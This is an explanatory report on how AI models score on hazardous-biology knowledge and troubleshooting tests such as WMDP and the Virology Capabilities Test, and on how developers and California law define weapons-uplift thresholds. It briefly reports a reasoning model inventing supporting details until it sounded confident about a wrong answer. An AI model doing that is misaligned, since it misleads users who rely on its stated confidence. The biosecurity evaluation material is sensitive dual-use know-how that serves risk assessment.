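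DeepSeek reported a similar result. An early version of R1, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, scored 17.8% on SimpleQA, then 28.2% after a round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The model can hardly have learned the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests by solving mathematics and programming problems, so the training must have made facts it already knew easier to recall.

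Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts. In one experiment they replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that printing dots barely helped the models of that time. Models trained to reason can apparently use the extra computation even when the words are meaningless, but filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the answers worse.

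The content of the reasoning matters too, because recalling one fact makes related facts easier to recall. When Gemini was asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts out of the model's reasoning, removed any that stated the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. This restored most of the benefit they had measured over repeated attempts.

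This process can go wrong because the model may invent the facts it uses as prompts. On the corrected SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact the researchers could check in the reasoning was true, but 26.4% were correct when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

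Longer thinking does not keep improving recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, increasing how much the models thought before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens.

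Most of the new errors came from questions the models had previously declined to answer. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B first wrongly suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then added invented supporting details until it wrote that it was fairly sure. Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. If a fact follows no pattern, as with a stranger's birthday, processing inside a fixed model cannot add to the information the model already contains about it.

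These results are compatible with those of Calderon and Gekhman, who mainly compared some thinking with none. A little thinking recovers many stored facts, and after that a model has little left to recover. Models can also get better at recall with training, because developers have mostly trained them on mathematics and code. When Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on trivia, its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The same training raised its score on SimpleQA, which tests much more obscure facts, only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

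### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A related dispute concerns the reasoning itself. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems that it previously could not, or it might only make the model more consistent at problems it could already solve now and then. Researchers usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then:

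pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but also makes it lose a few others. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning,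 however, did increase the range of problems it could solve.

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes, since a model that makes many attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, the trained models scored higher than the original models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had foreseen the problem and read the original models' solutions to the hardest questions they solved. In a set of school word problems, 24 of 25 such questions had at least one correctly reasoned solution. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess would rarely pass all the tests. Luck therefore explains some of the original models' success, but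 probably not all of it.

A second reply accepts the finding but attributes it to how training problems are usually chosen, since a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training needs added structure before rewards on such problems become informative, and that a suitable curriculum can then extend what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that the standard method mostly preserves the original model's range, but also notes an argument that this holds only in fields where the original model was already well trained. On balance, the published experiments favour the view that standard reinforcement learning mainly adds reliability, but they used fairly small open models and are weaker evidence about the leading developers' much longer training.

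GPQA cannot show whether the gain comes from reasoning or knowledge, because random guessing among four options finds the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time. The distinction also matters less for security than it may seem. A model that is right once in 128 attempts is of little use to a novice, who cannot tell which answer is correct. A program can check code, but no comparable check exists for most laboratory advice. For someone who cannot check the answers, a model that becomes reliable has in practice gained a new ability.

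Reliability matters even more in long tasks because errors accumulate. A model that can do every step, but gets each one right only 90% of the time, completes 50 steps in a row in about 0.5% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would do so in 36% of attempts.

### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how knowledge and reasoning combine. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system. Suppose a question needs one fact, which the model recalls with probability r, followed by five steps of reasoning, each of which is right with probability s. If the steps are independent and the model cannot guess the answer:

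probability of success = r × s⁵

| | s = 0.90 | s = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.95 | 56% | 86% |
| r = 0.60 | 35% | 54% |

Better reasoning multiplies the chance of success by about 1.5 in both rows, but it adds 30 percentage points when the model almost always recalls the fact and only 19 when it often does not. Recall also limits the success rate, because with r at 0.60 even perfect reasoning would succeed no more than 60% of the time. Physics questions in GPQA resemble the upper row, since the necessary equations are in standard textbooks, while questions about practical biology are more like the lower row.

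The mathematical model treats r and s as separate, but the recall experiments suggest that reasoning training raises both. Suppose the language model has stored every fact it fails to recall, and thinking recovers 40% of them, the low end of what Calderon and colleagues measured. Then r rises from 0.60 to 0.76, and success rises from 35% to 69% instead of to 54%. If the language model never learned those facts, and thinking recovers only 10% of them by inference, r rises to 0.64 and success to 58%.

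Questions that need several obscure facts are harder still. If a question needs three facts and the model has each with probability r = 0.60, it has all three only 22% of the time, so better reasoning makes little difference.

### What this means for hazardous fields

Work in a hazardous field, like any laboratory science, draws on both knowledge that can be derived from general principles and facts that have to be measured. A microbiologist can calculate when a bacterial culture will reach a given density from its doubling time, but someone must first have measured the doubling time. Reasoning models should therefore improve most at tasks that rely heavily on general principles, such as planning, calculation and working out why an experiment failed. They should improve less where success depends on an obscure measurement, and least where it depends on tacit knowledge.

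A model with a search tool may be able to look up published facts that it can't recall. In the illustrative model, using search to raise r from 0.60 to 0.95 adds 21 percentage points to the weaker reasoner's success rate and 32 to the stronger one's. Search and stronger reasoning together raise success from 35% to 86%, which is more than the sum of their separate gains. A test without web access can therefore considerably underestimate what a reasoning model could do with search. Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data would lower r, but it would protect less if the model could find the same facts online.

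Evaluators testing which hazardous facts a model has stored should turn thinking on, since a model may fail to produce a stored fact when it must answer immediately. They should also count wrong answers separately from refusals to guess. A model that thinks longer may attempt more questions and confidently give more wrong answers. These could mislead a novice, but an expert would be more likely to notice them.

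It is uncertain how far these findings apply to weapons-related knowledge. Calderon and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia, which are much better represented in training data than the details of specialised laboratory work. Li and colleagues deliberately left weapon science out of their suite. The strongest models may store nearly all the facts in an encyclopedia and still lack much of what a practising virologist knows.

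## Do models now beat experts on hazard-relevant questions?

Models now beat experts on written questions by a wide margin. On a test built from problems that virologists have met in their own laboratories, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities average 22%. Models first passed the typical expert on this test in early 2024, before reasoning models existed, and their lead has grown since. But the human scores come from individuals working alone under very strict marking, so the difference in practical understanding is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

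### Testing dangerous knowledge without publishing it

A public exam on weapons could also serve as a study guide, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers knowledge close to the dangerous material. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A question may cover something a weapon-maker would have to learn first, a less sensitive topic in the same area, or one component of a larger task. A model that knows the related science well probably knows much of the dangerous material too.

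*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, written by academics and consultants. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers helped to check the set against US export controls. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. The conference version of the paper has 3,668 questions, and another version has 4,157.

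The researchers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, then used them privately to check whether the public questions were a good substitute. Two open models got about the same share right in both sets. When the researchers tried to erase hazardous knowledge from the models, both scores fell but stayed close. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones, at least for small models.

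A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. A model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but Li, Pan and colleagues point out that a model that scores well may still be unable to combine the facts into a workable sequence of steps.

Models overtook experts on WMDP some time ago. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports scores of about 87% for o1 and 60% for human experts. Yi-34B, an open model from 2023, had already scored 76% on the biology questions. In tests for Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick, which has no reasoning training, scored 86.4% on biology, and OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.3%. Reasoning evidently makes little difference to this kind of recall, and the biology questions no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

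### From facts to failed experiments

Laboratory protocols are a harder test because the solver has to understand what each step is for. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, has 82 multiple-choice questions based on published protocols. Each question presents a protocol with a step altered or removed and describes a problem that might result. The model has to work out which step to correct. The protocols are ordinary, so the questions contain nothing dangerous. In Justen's 2025 comparison, the best ProtocolQA score had more than doubled since late 2022, but he did not report models beating experts on it.

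In BioLP-Bench, the model reads a protocol that contains one serious mistake and several harmless changes, and must identify the mistake in its own words, without answer options. The four open models in Meta's report found the mistake between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

Some developers also have private tests that come closer to weapons work. To build Meta's test, specialists listed laboratory tasks that would matter for harmful organisms and rewrote them around proxies, organisms with similar properties but less potential for harm. GPT-OSS-120B scored 76.5% on 200 questions with a single correct option and 42.2% on 100 questions with several correct options. The drop gives some idea of how much the format matters, although the questions themselves also differed.

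### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety to measure how well AI models give the advice that researchers usually get from an experienced colleague. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

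Other virologists reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio discarded the ones they could answer. This left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The remaining techniques are all standard in beneficial research, and many are dual-use.

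VCT has an open-ended version, but the standard scores come from a multiple-response format. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the developer of an open-weight model ran the updated version of the test, each question has between four and ten statements. The solver must select every correct statement and no incorrect one, and there is no partial credit:

accuracy = questions with exactly the right set of statements selected / all questions

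Requiring a solver to judge every statement correctly is much stricter than GPQA's format, in which the solver picks one option from four. If a question has six statements and a solver judges each correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is q⁶.

| Statements judged correctly | Questions fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.6% |
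| 78% | 23% |
| 87% | 43% |
| 92% | 61% |

The last three rows are close to the actual scores of the human experts, o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If every question had six statements, experts who scored 22% might still be judging nearly 80% of the statements correctly. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because misunderstanding a situation tends to lead to several wrong answers at once. Even so, a score nearly three times the experts' does not indicate nearly three times their knowledge.

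SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the specialities that person had named. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the virologists, who could use the internet, scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. It outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had been given. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% (81st percentile among the experts), and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% (75th percentile).

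Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. Neither it nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a reasoning model, so reasoning does not explain how models first pulled ahead. But reasoning does seem to help more with troubleshooting than with recall. GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, tied with Llama 4 Maverick, which is not one, on WMDP's biology questions. In Meta's tests, however, GPT-OSS-120B scored 40.7% to Maverick's 27.3% on VCT's text-only questions, and 25.0% to 15.9% on BioLP-Bench.

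The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so this comparison is only suggestive. Meta's Code World Model also reasons before it answers, but it is a small model specialised in programming, and it scored 23.8% on the same VCT questions. A model apparently needs both reasoning and extensive knowledge of biology to do well on this test.

### Why experts score so low

Models may do better than people because each official answer represents the consensus of several virologists. Strict marking cannot explain the gap, since it lowers everyone's score. SecureBio found that individual experts were worse at identifying the consensus than it had expected. Virologists specialise in particular viruses and techniques, and when an experiment fails they show the results to colleagues who know other methods. They could not do this during the test. A model has learned from papers, patents and online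 forums across the field, and SecureBio thinks its answers reflect a kind of "wisdom of the crowd".

The result therefore shows that o3 gave better answers than nearly any single virologist, but not that it would beat a team of them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has supported a comparison between models and groups of experts working together. The more useful baseline depends on who might misuse a model. A novice working alone has no virologist to ask, so even advice at the level of one good expert would be new. A well-staffed weapons programme already has a group of specialists, so a model would have to beat the group to add much.

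Errors in the official answers could also explain the low human scores, and SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer. But the answers can't be mostly arbitrary, because a model matched them exactly on 61% of the questions, and guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time in the six-statement example.

A more serious possibility is that models use clues in the wording. If correct statements tended to be longer or more cautious than incorrect ones, for instance, a model could score well without understanding the experiment. SecureBio has since produced VCT-v2, a 279-question update that is more resistant to such shortcuts. Experts score 21.1% on its 107 text-only questions, about the same as on the original test. If models had relied heavily on clues that the new version removed, their scores should have dropped.

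### GPT-6.2 Astra and the other knowledge tests

OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 61% on both versions, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2. That is about 3 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on each version and level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the original. SecureBio now puts the expert baseline at 21.6%.

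SecureBio keeps three other knowledge tests private, so their questions are less likely than GPQA's to end up in training data. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work and troubleshooting. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the same kinds of tasks for pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially important. World-Class Biology consists of research scenarios that require knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and models answer in free text.

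The table compares the experts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio tested in mid-2026 for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and with the best of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested in November 2026. The expert figures are approximate, and Reflection AI's VCT result is for the text-only part of VCT-v2.

| Test | Questions | Experts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best open-weight model |
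|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 322 | 22% | 54% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 31% | – | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 60% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 68% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every individual human expert on all four tests. The open-weight models came close to it in virology and molecular biology, but the best of them was 20 points behind on World-Class Biology. This fits the earlier finding that obscure facts limit a model more than familiar ones do. The experts' 14% on that test is a weak benchmark, though, because most specialists will do badly on a test of what only a few people know.

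GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor on human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. SecureBio called the changes mixed and saw no distinct step up in biological ability. The tests have so few questions that small changes in score are weak evidence of a change in ability. A score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points on either of the two smallest tests, and of 2.7 points on VCT. The longer trend on VCT is clearer: OpenAI's models rose from 44% in April 2025 to 61% in November 2026.

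Differences in set-up can produce changes of similar size. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model had used web search in the original run and the models it was compared with had not. The small correction suggests that web search helps little with questions this specialised. The corrected score is well below the 68% scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals might explain part of that gap, because they can make a newer model look as though it knows less.

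### When a model refuses to answer

Many tests mark a refusal as wrong, so evaluators often publish a refusal-corrected score, which they calculate in different ways. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and refuses the other 30. Its raw score is 60%. SecureBio leaves out the refused questions, which would give 60/70, or 86%. OpenAI has instead counted refusals as correct, which would give 90%. This is a cautious estimate because it assumes the model could have correctly answered every question it refused.

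OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 in October 2026 to approved organisations doing biological research. According to Infobae, it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra and received no further training, but is allowed to answer more questions about dual-use biology. Any difference between their scores on a knowledge test should therefore come from which questions each model refuses.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 the questions on biological risk that it had developed with Gryphon Scientific, and took each model's most common answer from 32 attempts. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. From the raw scores alone, GPT-Rosalind-6 would seem to know far more than GPT-6 Astra.

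Leaving out refusals gives roughly 89% for GPT-6 Astra and 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6, so the 15-point gap shrinks to about 3 points. These figures are estimates because the refusal rates and scores seem to be counted slightly differently. OpenAI's own corrected score for GPT-Rosalind-6, which counts refusals as correct, is 85.0%. The company treats 80% on this test as one sign of High capability, and GPT-Rosalind-6 reaches that threshold only with the correction.

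Excluding refusals makes a model's score unreliable when it refuses many questions. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had higher refusal-corrected scores on the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, but those two models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100, the standard error of its score on the other ten is about 15 points. Those ten may also be the least sensitive questions, which could be easier or harder than the rest.

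Refusal rates can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to highly dangerous. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A score that depends on refusals may be out of date within weeks.

Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of these problems, but outside evaluators can test one only if the developer gives them access. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, including one without refusal training. Four versions scored about 59% to 62% on VCT after correction, so the headline figure of 61% does not depend much on how SecureBio handled refusals.

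### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The public evidence on chemical weapons comes mostly from recall tests. WMDP has about 400 chemistry questions, and the four open models in Meta's report scored between 64.6% and 76.5% on them. Each model scored 10 to 17 points lower on chemistry than on biology. Models may know less about hazardous chemistry than about hazardous biology, or the chemistry questions may just be harder.

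VCT has no well-known counterpart in chemistry, with questions written by practising chemists and scores from a matched group of experts. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", but none of their titles mentions chemistry. It is therefore uncertain whether models beat chemists at practical troubleshooting. Chemistry scores may also be a poorer guide to danger because, as Li, Pan and colleagues note, many procedures would be much harder outside a well-equipped laboratory.

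There are hardly any public results for radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers consider the risk too remote to test. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models, considers an attacker working at home and leaves nuclear weapons out of its tests because the components are so difficult to obtain, assemble and deliver. It adds that testing for nuclear risk remains important for the most capable models.

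Secrecy is probably another reason for the lack of public scores on nuclear weapon design. Governments classify much of what matters about the subject, so an independent group could not write questions on that material, have outside experts check them and publish the scores, as SecureBio does for virology. A thorough test would need official involvement, and its results might well stay secret. The lack of public scores is therefore not evidence that models know little about the subject.

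### Can a good answer replace laboratory skill?

None of these scores shows that a model can help someone do an experiment, and Reflection AI acknowledges this about its own results. A beginner may not know enough to ask the kind of question found in VCT.

SecureBio accepts this to some degree, but argues that a beginner can get a long way with tutorials, manuals and the same AI models, then get stuck on the sort of problem that usually requires an experienced colleague. VCT consists of these problems, chosen by people who have faced them. A model that solves them could help a beginner past an obstacle that other sources don't remove.

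This is a good answer to the claim that the questions are too advanced to matter, but it does not address manual skill and assumes that beginners will reach the difficult problems.

Some evidence goes beyond exam questions. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) reported that SecureBio's team had checked AI-written protocols in a laboratory. This shows that a model's instructions can work in practice, but not that an untrained person could follow them. SecureBio's specialists also questioned GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio reported that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although the experts still had to make up for its limited judgement.

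SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part in VCT whether a model that did this well would make them more productive, and almost all predicted large gains. None of them was using a language model in their work at the time, so they based their predictions on their knowledge of the problems and had not tried the advice at the bench.

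## Where do developers and laws set the danger threshold?

Developers and laws define the danger threshold by what a model enables people to do, so outscoring virologists on a written test does not by itself put a model over the threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a known-threat threshold, for models that would give people with modest skills or resources significant help towards an existing kind of weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a novel-threat threshold, for models that would help capable teams create a new kind. The developers' definitions differ in how harmful the weapon must be, how much help is too much, and which resources the model's help is compared with. OpenAI and Anthropic have also rewritten their definitions. The rules in California and the EU leave most of the detail to developers.

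### The definitions side by side

OpenAI's current thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table also includes Anthropic's earlier pair, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, from the 2025 version of that policy, and the first wording of CB-2. That wording and Google DeepMind's threshold are taken from quotations in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of company policies by Anterola, Ball and colleagues.

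| Threshold | Wording from | Who gets help | Towards what | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | April 2025 | Anyone with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful", and enough to enable them | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | April 2025 | An expert, or nobody because the model does the work | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated or new biological threat made without human involvement | Enough to enable it | Not stated |
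| Anthropic CBRN-3 | May 2025 | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Any CBRN weapon | "Significantly help" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic CBRN-4 | May 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources | CBRN weapons, including new designs | "Substantially uplift" | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-1 | 2026 | As for CBRN-3 | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
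| Anthropic CB-2, first wording | Early 2026 | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2, current wording | May 2026 | A well-funded team with recent PhD graduates | New weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 | "Functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
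| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | The company's reference scenarios | Enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated |

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and it must stop developing a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. Anthropic expected in 2025 that CBRN-4 would require stricter protections than any it then had. Its 2026 policy is less demanding. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It lists stronger measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

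### From four levels to two

OpenAI first set four levels in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. A Low model was about as useful for weapons work as a textbook or search engine. A Medium model gave experts meaningfully better help with a known threat, which is close to what OpenAI later concluded about o1. A model reached High if someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could use it to create a CBRN threat, or if an expert could use it to develop a new one. It reached Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, if anyone could use it to create a known one, or if the model could carry out the whole process itself. OpenAI described the levels as speculative.

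The April 2025 revision dropped the Low and Medium levels, which had played no practical role in OpenAI's decisions. Its new definitions also left a gap between the two remaining levels, High and Critical. In 2023, a model that helped experts create a new but fairly weak threat counted as High, because OpenAI considered this an early sign of catastrophic threats. High now covers only novices and known threats, and Critical covers only highly dangerous new threats, so such a model fits neither. Helping people with no training used to count as Critical and presumably now counts as High.

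OpenAI also took nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main thresholds in 2025, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It kept chemical weapons, but gave priority to biological tests and used them as the indicator for both, because biological weapons could do more harm. This choice may partly explain why so few demanding tests of hazardous chemistry exist.

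### How much help, and compared with what?

Most of these definitions are vaguest about how much help a model must give. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 revision, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Words such as "significantly" also don't settle whether to count the ratio or the number of extra successes. If one in 10,000 people would succeed at a task without help, a model that doubles the success rate adds one success. If 1,000 of them would succeed without help, a model that raises the rate by only half adds 500.

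Some thresholds also include a time limit. Under CBRN-3, Anthropic imagined an attacker with funding, no specialist expertise and up to a year to work. A model that could get such a person to the same point only after three years might not have counted. OpenAI's definition and the current wording of CB-1 have no time limit.

The year used for comparison can decide whether a model crosses the danger threshold. If developers compared each new model with everything already available, including other companies' models, the threshold would rise with every release. Once one model could coach a novice, the next one with the same ability would add nothing. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. Anthropic chose 2023 for CBRN-3 to measure how much risk the current generation of models was creating. As Anthropic admitted, this comparison is hard to make in practice, because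 researchers can't easily give a control group the internet as it was in 2023.

Measuring risk against a fixed year doesn't show whether one more release makes the world more dangerous. OpenAI addresses that separately. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards, but only if it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

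Google DeepMind's definition instead depends on expected harm, which combines the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage each would do. Anterola and colleagues show that, for cyberattacks, a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High definition but not DeepMind's. The same could happen in biology, where a model might be able to help any novice yet add little expected harm if hardly anyone would attempt an attack.

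### One model, several verdicts

A hypothetical model can coach a biology graduate through making a known weapon that could injure about 200 people. In trials with harmless stand-ins, it raises graduates' success rate from 10% to 30%. It can also save a team of PhD-level scientists several months of reading and data analysis on a project to create a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team would still need a world-leading specialist to finish.

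| Threshold | Crossed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Yes, on its wording | It enables people with basic training to make a known threat, although OpenAI says that its framework is about harm to thousands |
| OpenAI Critical | No | The experts still can't create the new weapon |
| CBRN-3 | Yes | The definition has no minimum level of damage |
| CB-1 | Probably not | 200 injuries may fall short of "catastrophic damages" |
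| CBRN-4 | Probably not | The team gets faster, but does not come close to a world-class state programme |
| CB-2, first wording | Arguably | Several months saved could be significant help |
| CB-2, current wording | No | The model does not replace the specialist |
| DeepMind's CBRN uplift 1 | Unclear | The answer depends on how many people would try |

The model and the evidence about it are the same in every row. Two companies could both honestly report testing the model against their known-threat thresholds, yet only one would have to add safeguards. Anthropic's verdict on it would also have changed between 2025 and 2026.

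### From helping experts to replacing one

Anthropic has rewritten its novel-threat threshold twice. It added the first version, CBRN-4, in March 2025 (Anthropic's version history, 2026). That definition covered state programmes, and its examples of sufficient help were designing new weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic's working test was whether a team with the skills of new PhD biologists could come close to a world-class state programme. By February 2026 its main concern was smaller teams with expert backing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called this "an inherently uncertain threat model".

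The phrase "significantly help" soon became a problem because models give scientists significant help with reading, programming and data analysis, and would give the same help to a team working on a weapon. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" met the threshold if its wording was taken at face value. The company considered that reading too literal because it did not match the risk the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably change the wording.

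On May 26, Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold to cover models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. With such a model, a well-funded team could complete the whole process without recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic said the change would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic called the change a clarification and said its earlier arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold also worked for the new one.

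The rewording drew comment in August, after Anthropic published its next risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described the threshold as one of two that the company had rewritten. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried that Anthropic would now consider no others.

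The new definition excludes a weapons programme that already employs a leading specialist and works twice as fast with a model, whereas substantial acceleration was one of the three examples under CBRN-4. But the new threshold is broader in one respect, because it covers weapons capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old one required damage far beyond it.

Mowshowitz also objected to how the threshold changed. Companies adopted such policies as promises to take a certain action if a model reached a certain level. He argues that they should keep these promises even when crossing the threshold seems harmless, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the crossing shouldn't count. He would still let companies relax a rule on good evidence, but he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher than it is now, especially when a model is about to cross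 the threshold.

Anthropic had a good reason to change the definition, since a threshold that many ordinary models meet cannot identify the dangerous ones. But the company admitted in April that its models met the literal text, then replaced the text in May and kept its earlier conclusions. Its board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, and no outside regulator has to agree. The new definition probably describes the danger better, but changing it this way makes the policy less convincing as a commitment.

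### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model can do so by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, among other ways. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so information available only from other AI models still counts.

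California's limit of 50 people is far lower than the companies' limits. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The coaching in the imaginary example might injure 200 people, so it could count as a catastrophic risk in California even though it probably falls short of CB-1.

SB 53 does not define "expert-level", but a model that gives better troubleshooting advice than 94% of virologists, as o3 did on the Virology Capabilities Test, would seem to qualify. To meet the law's threshold, the assistance must also create a material risk of a large incident, which a test of written answers can't establish.

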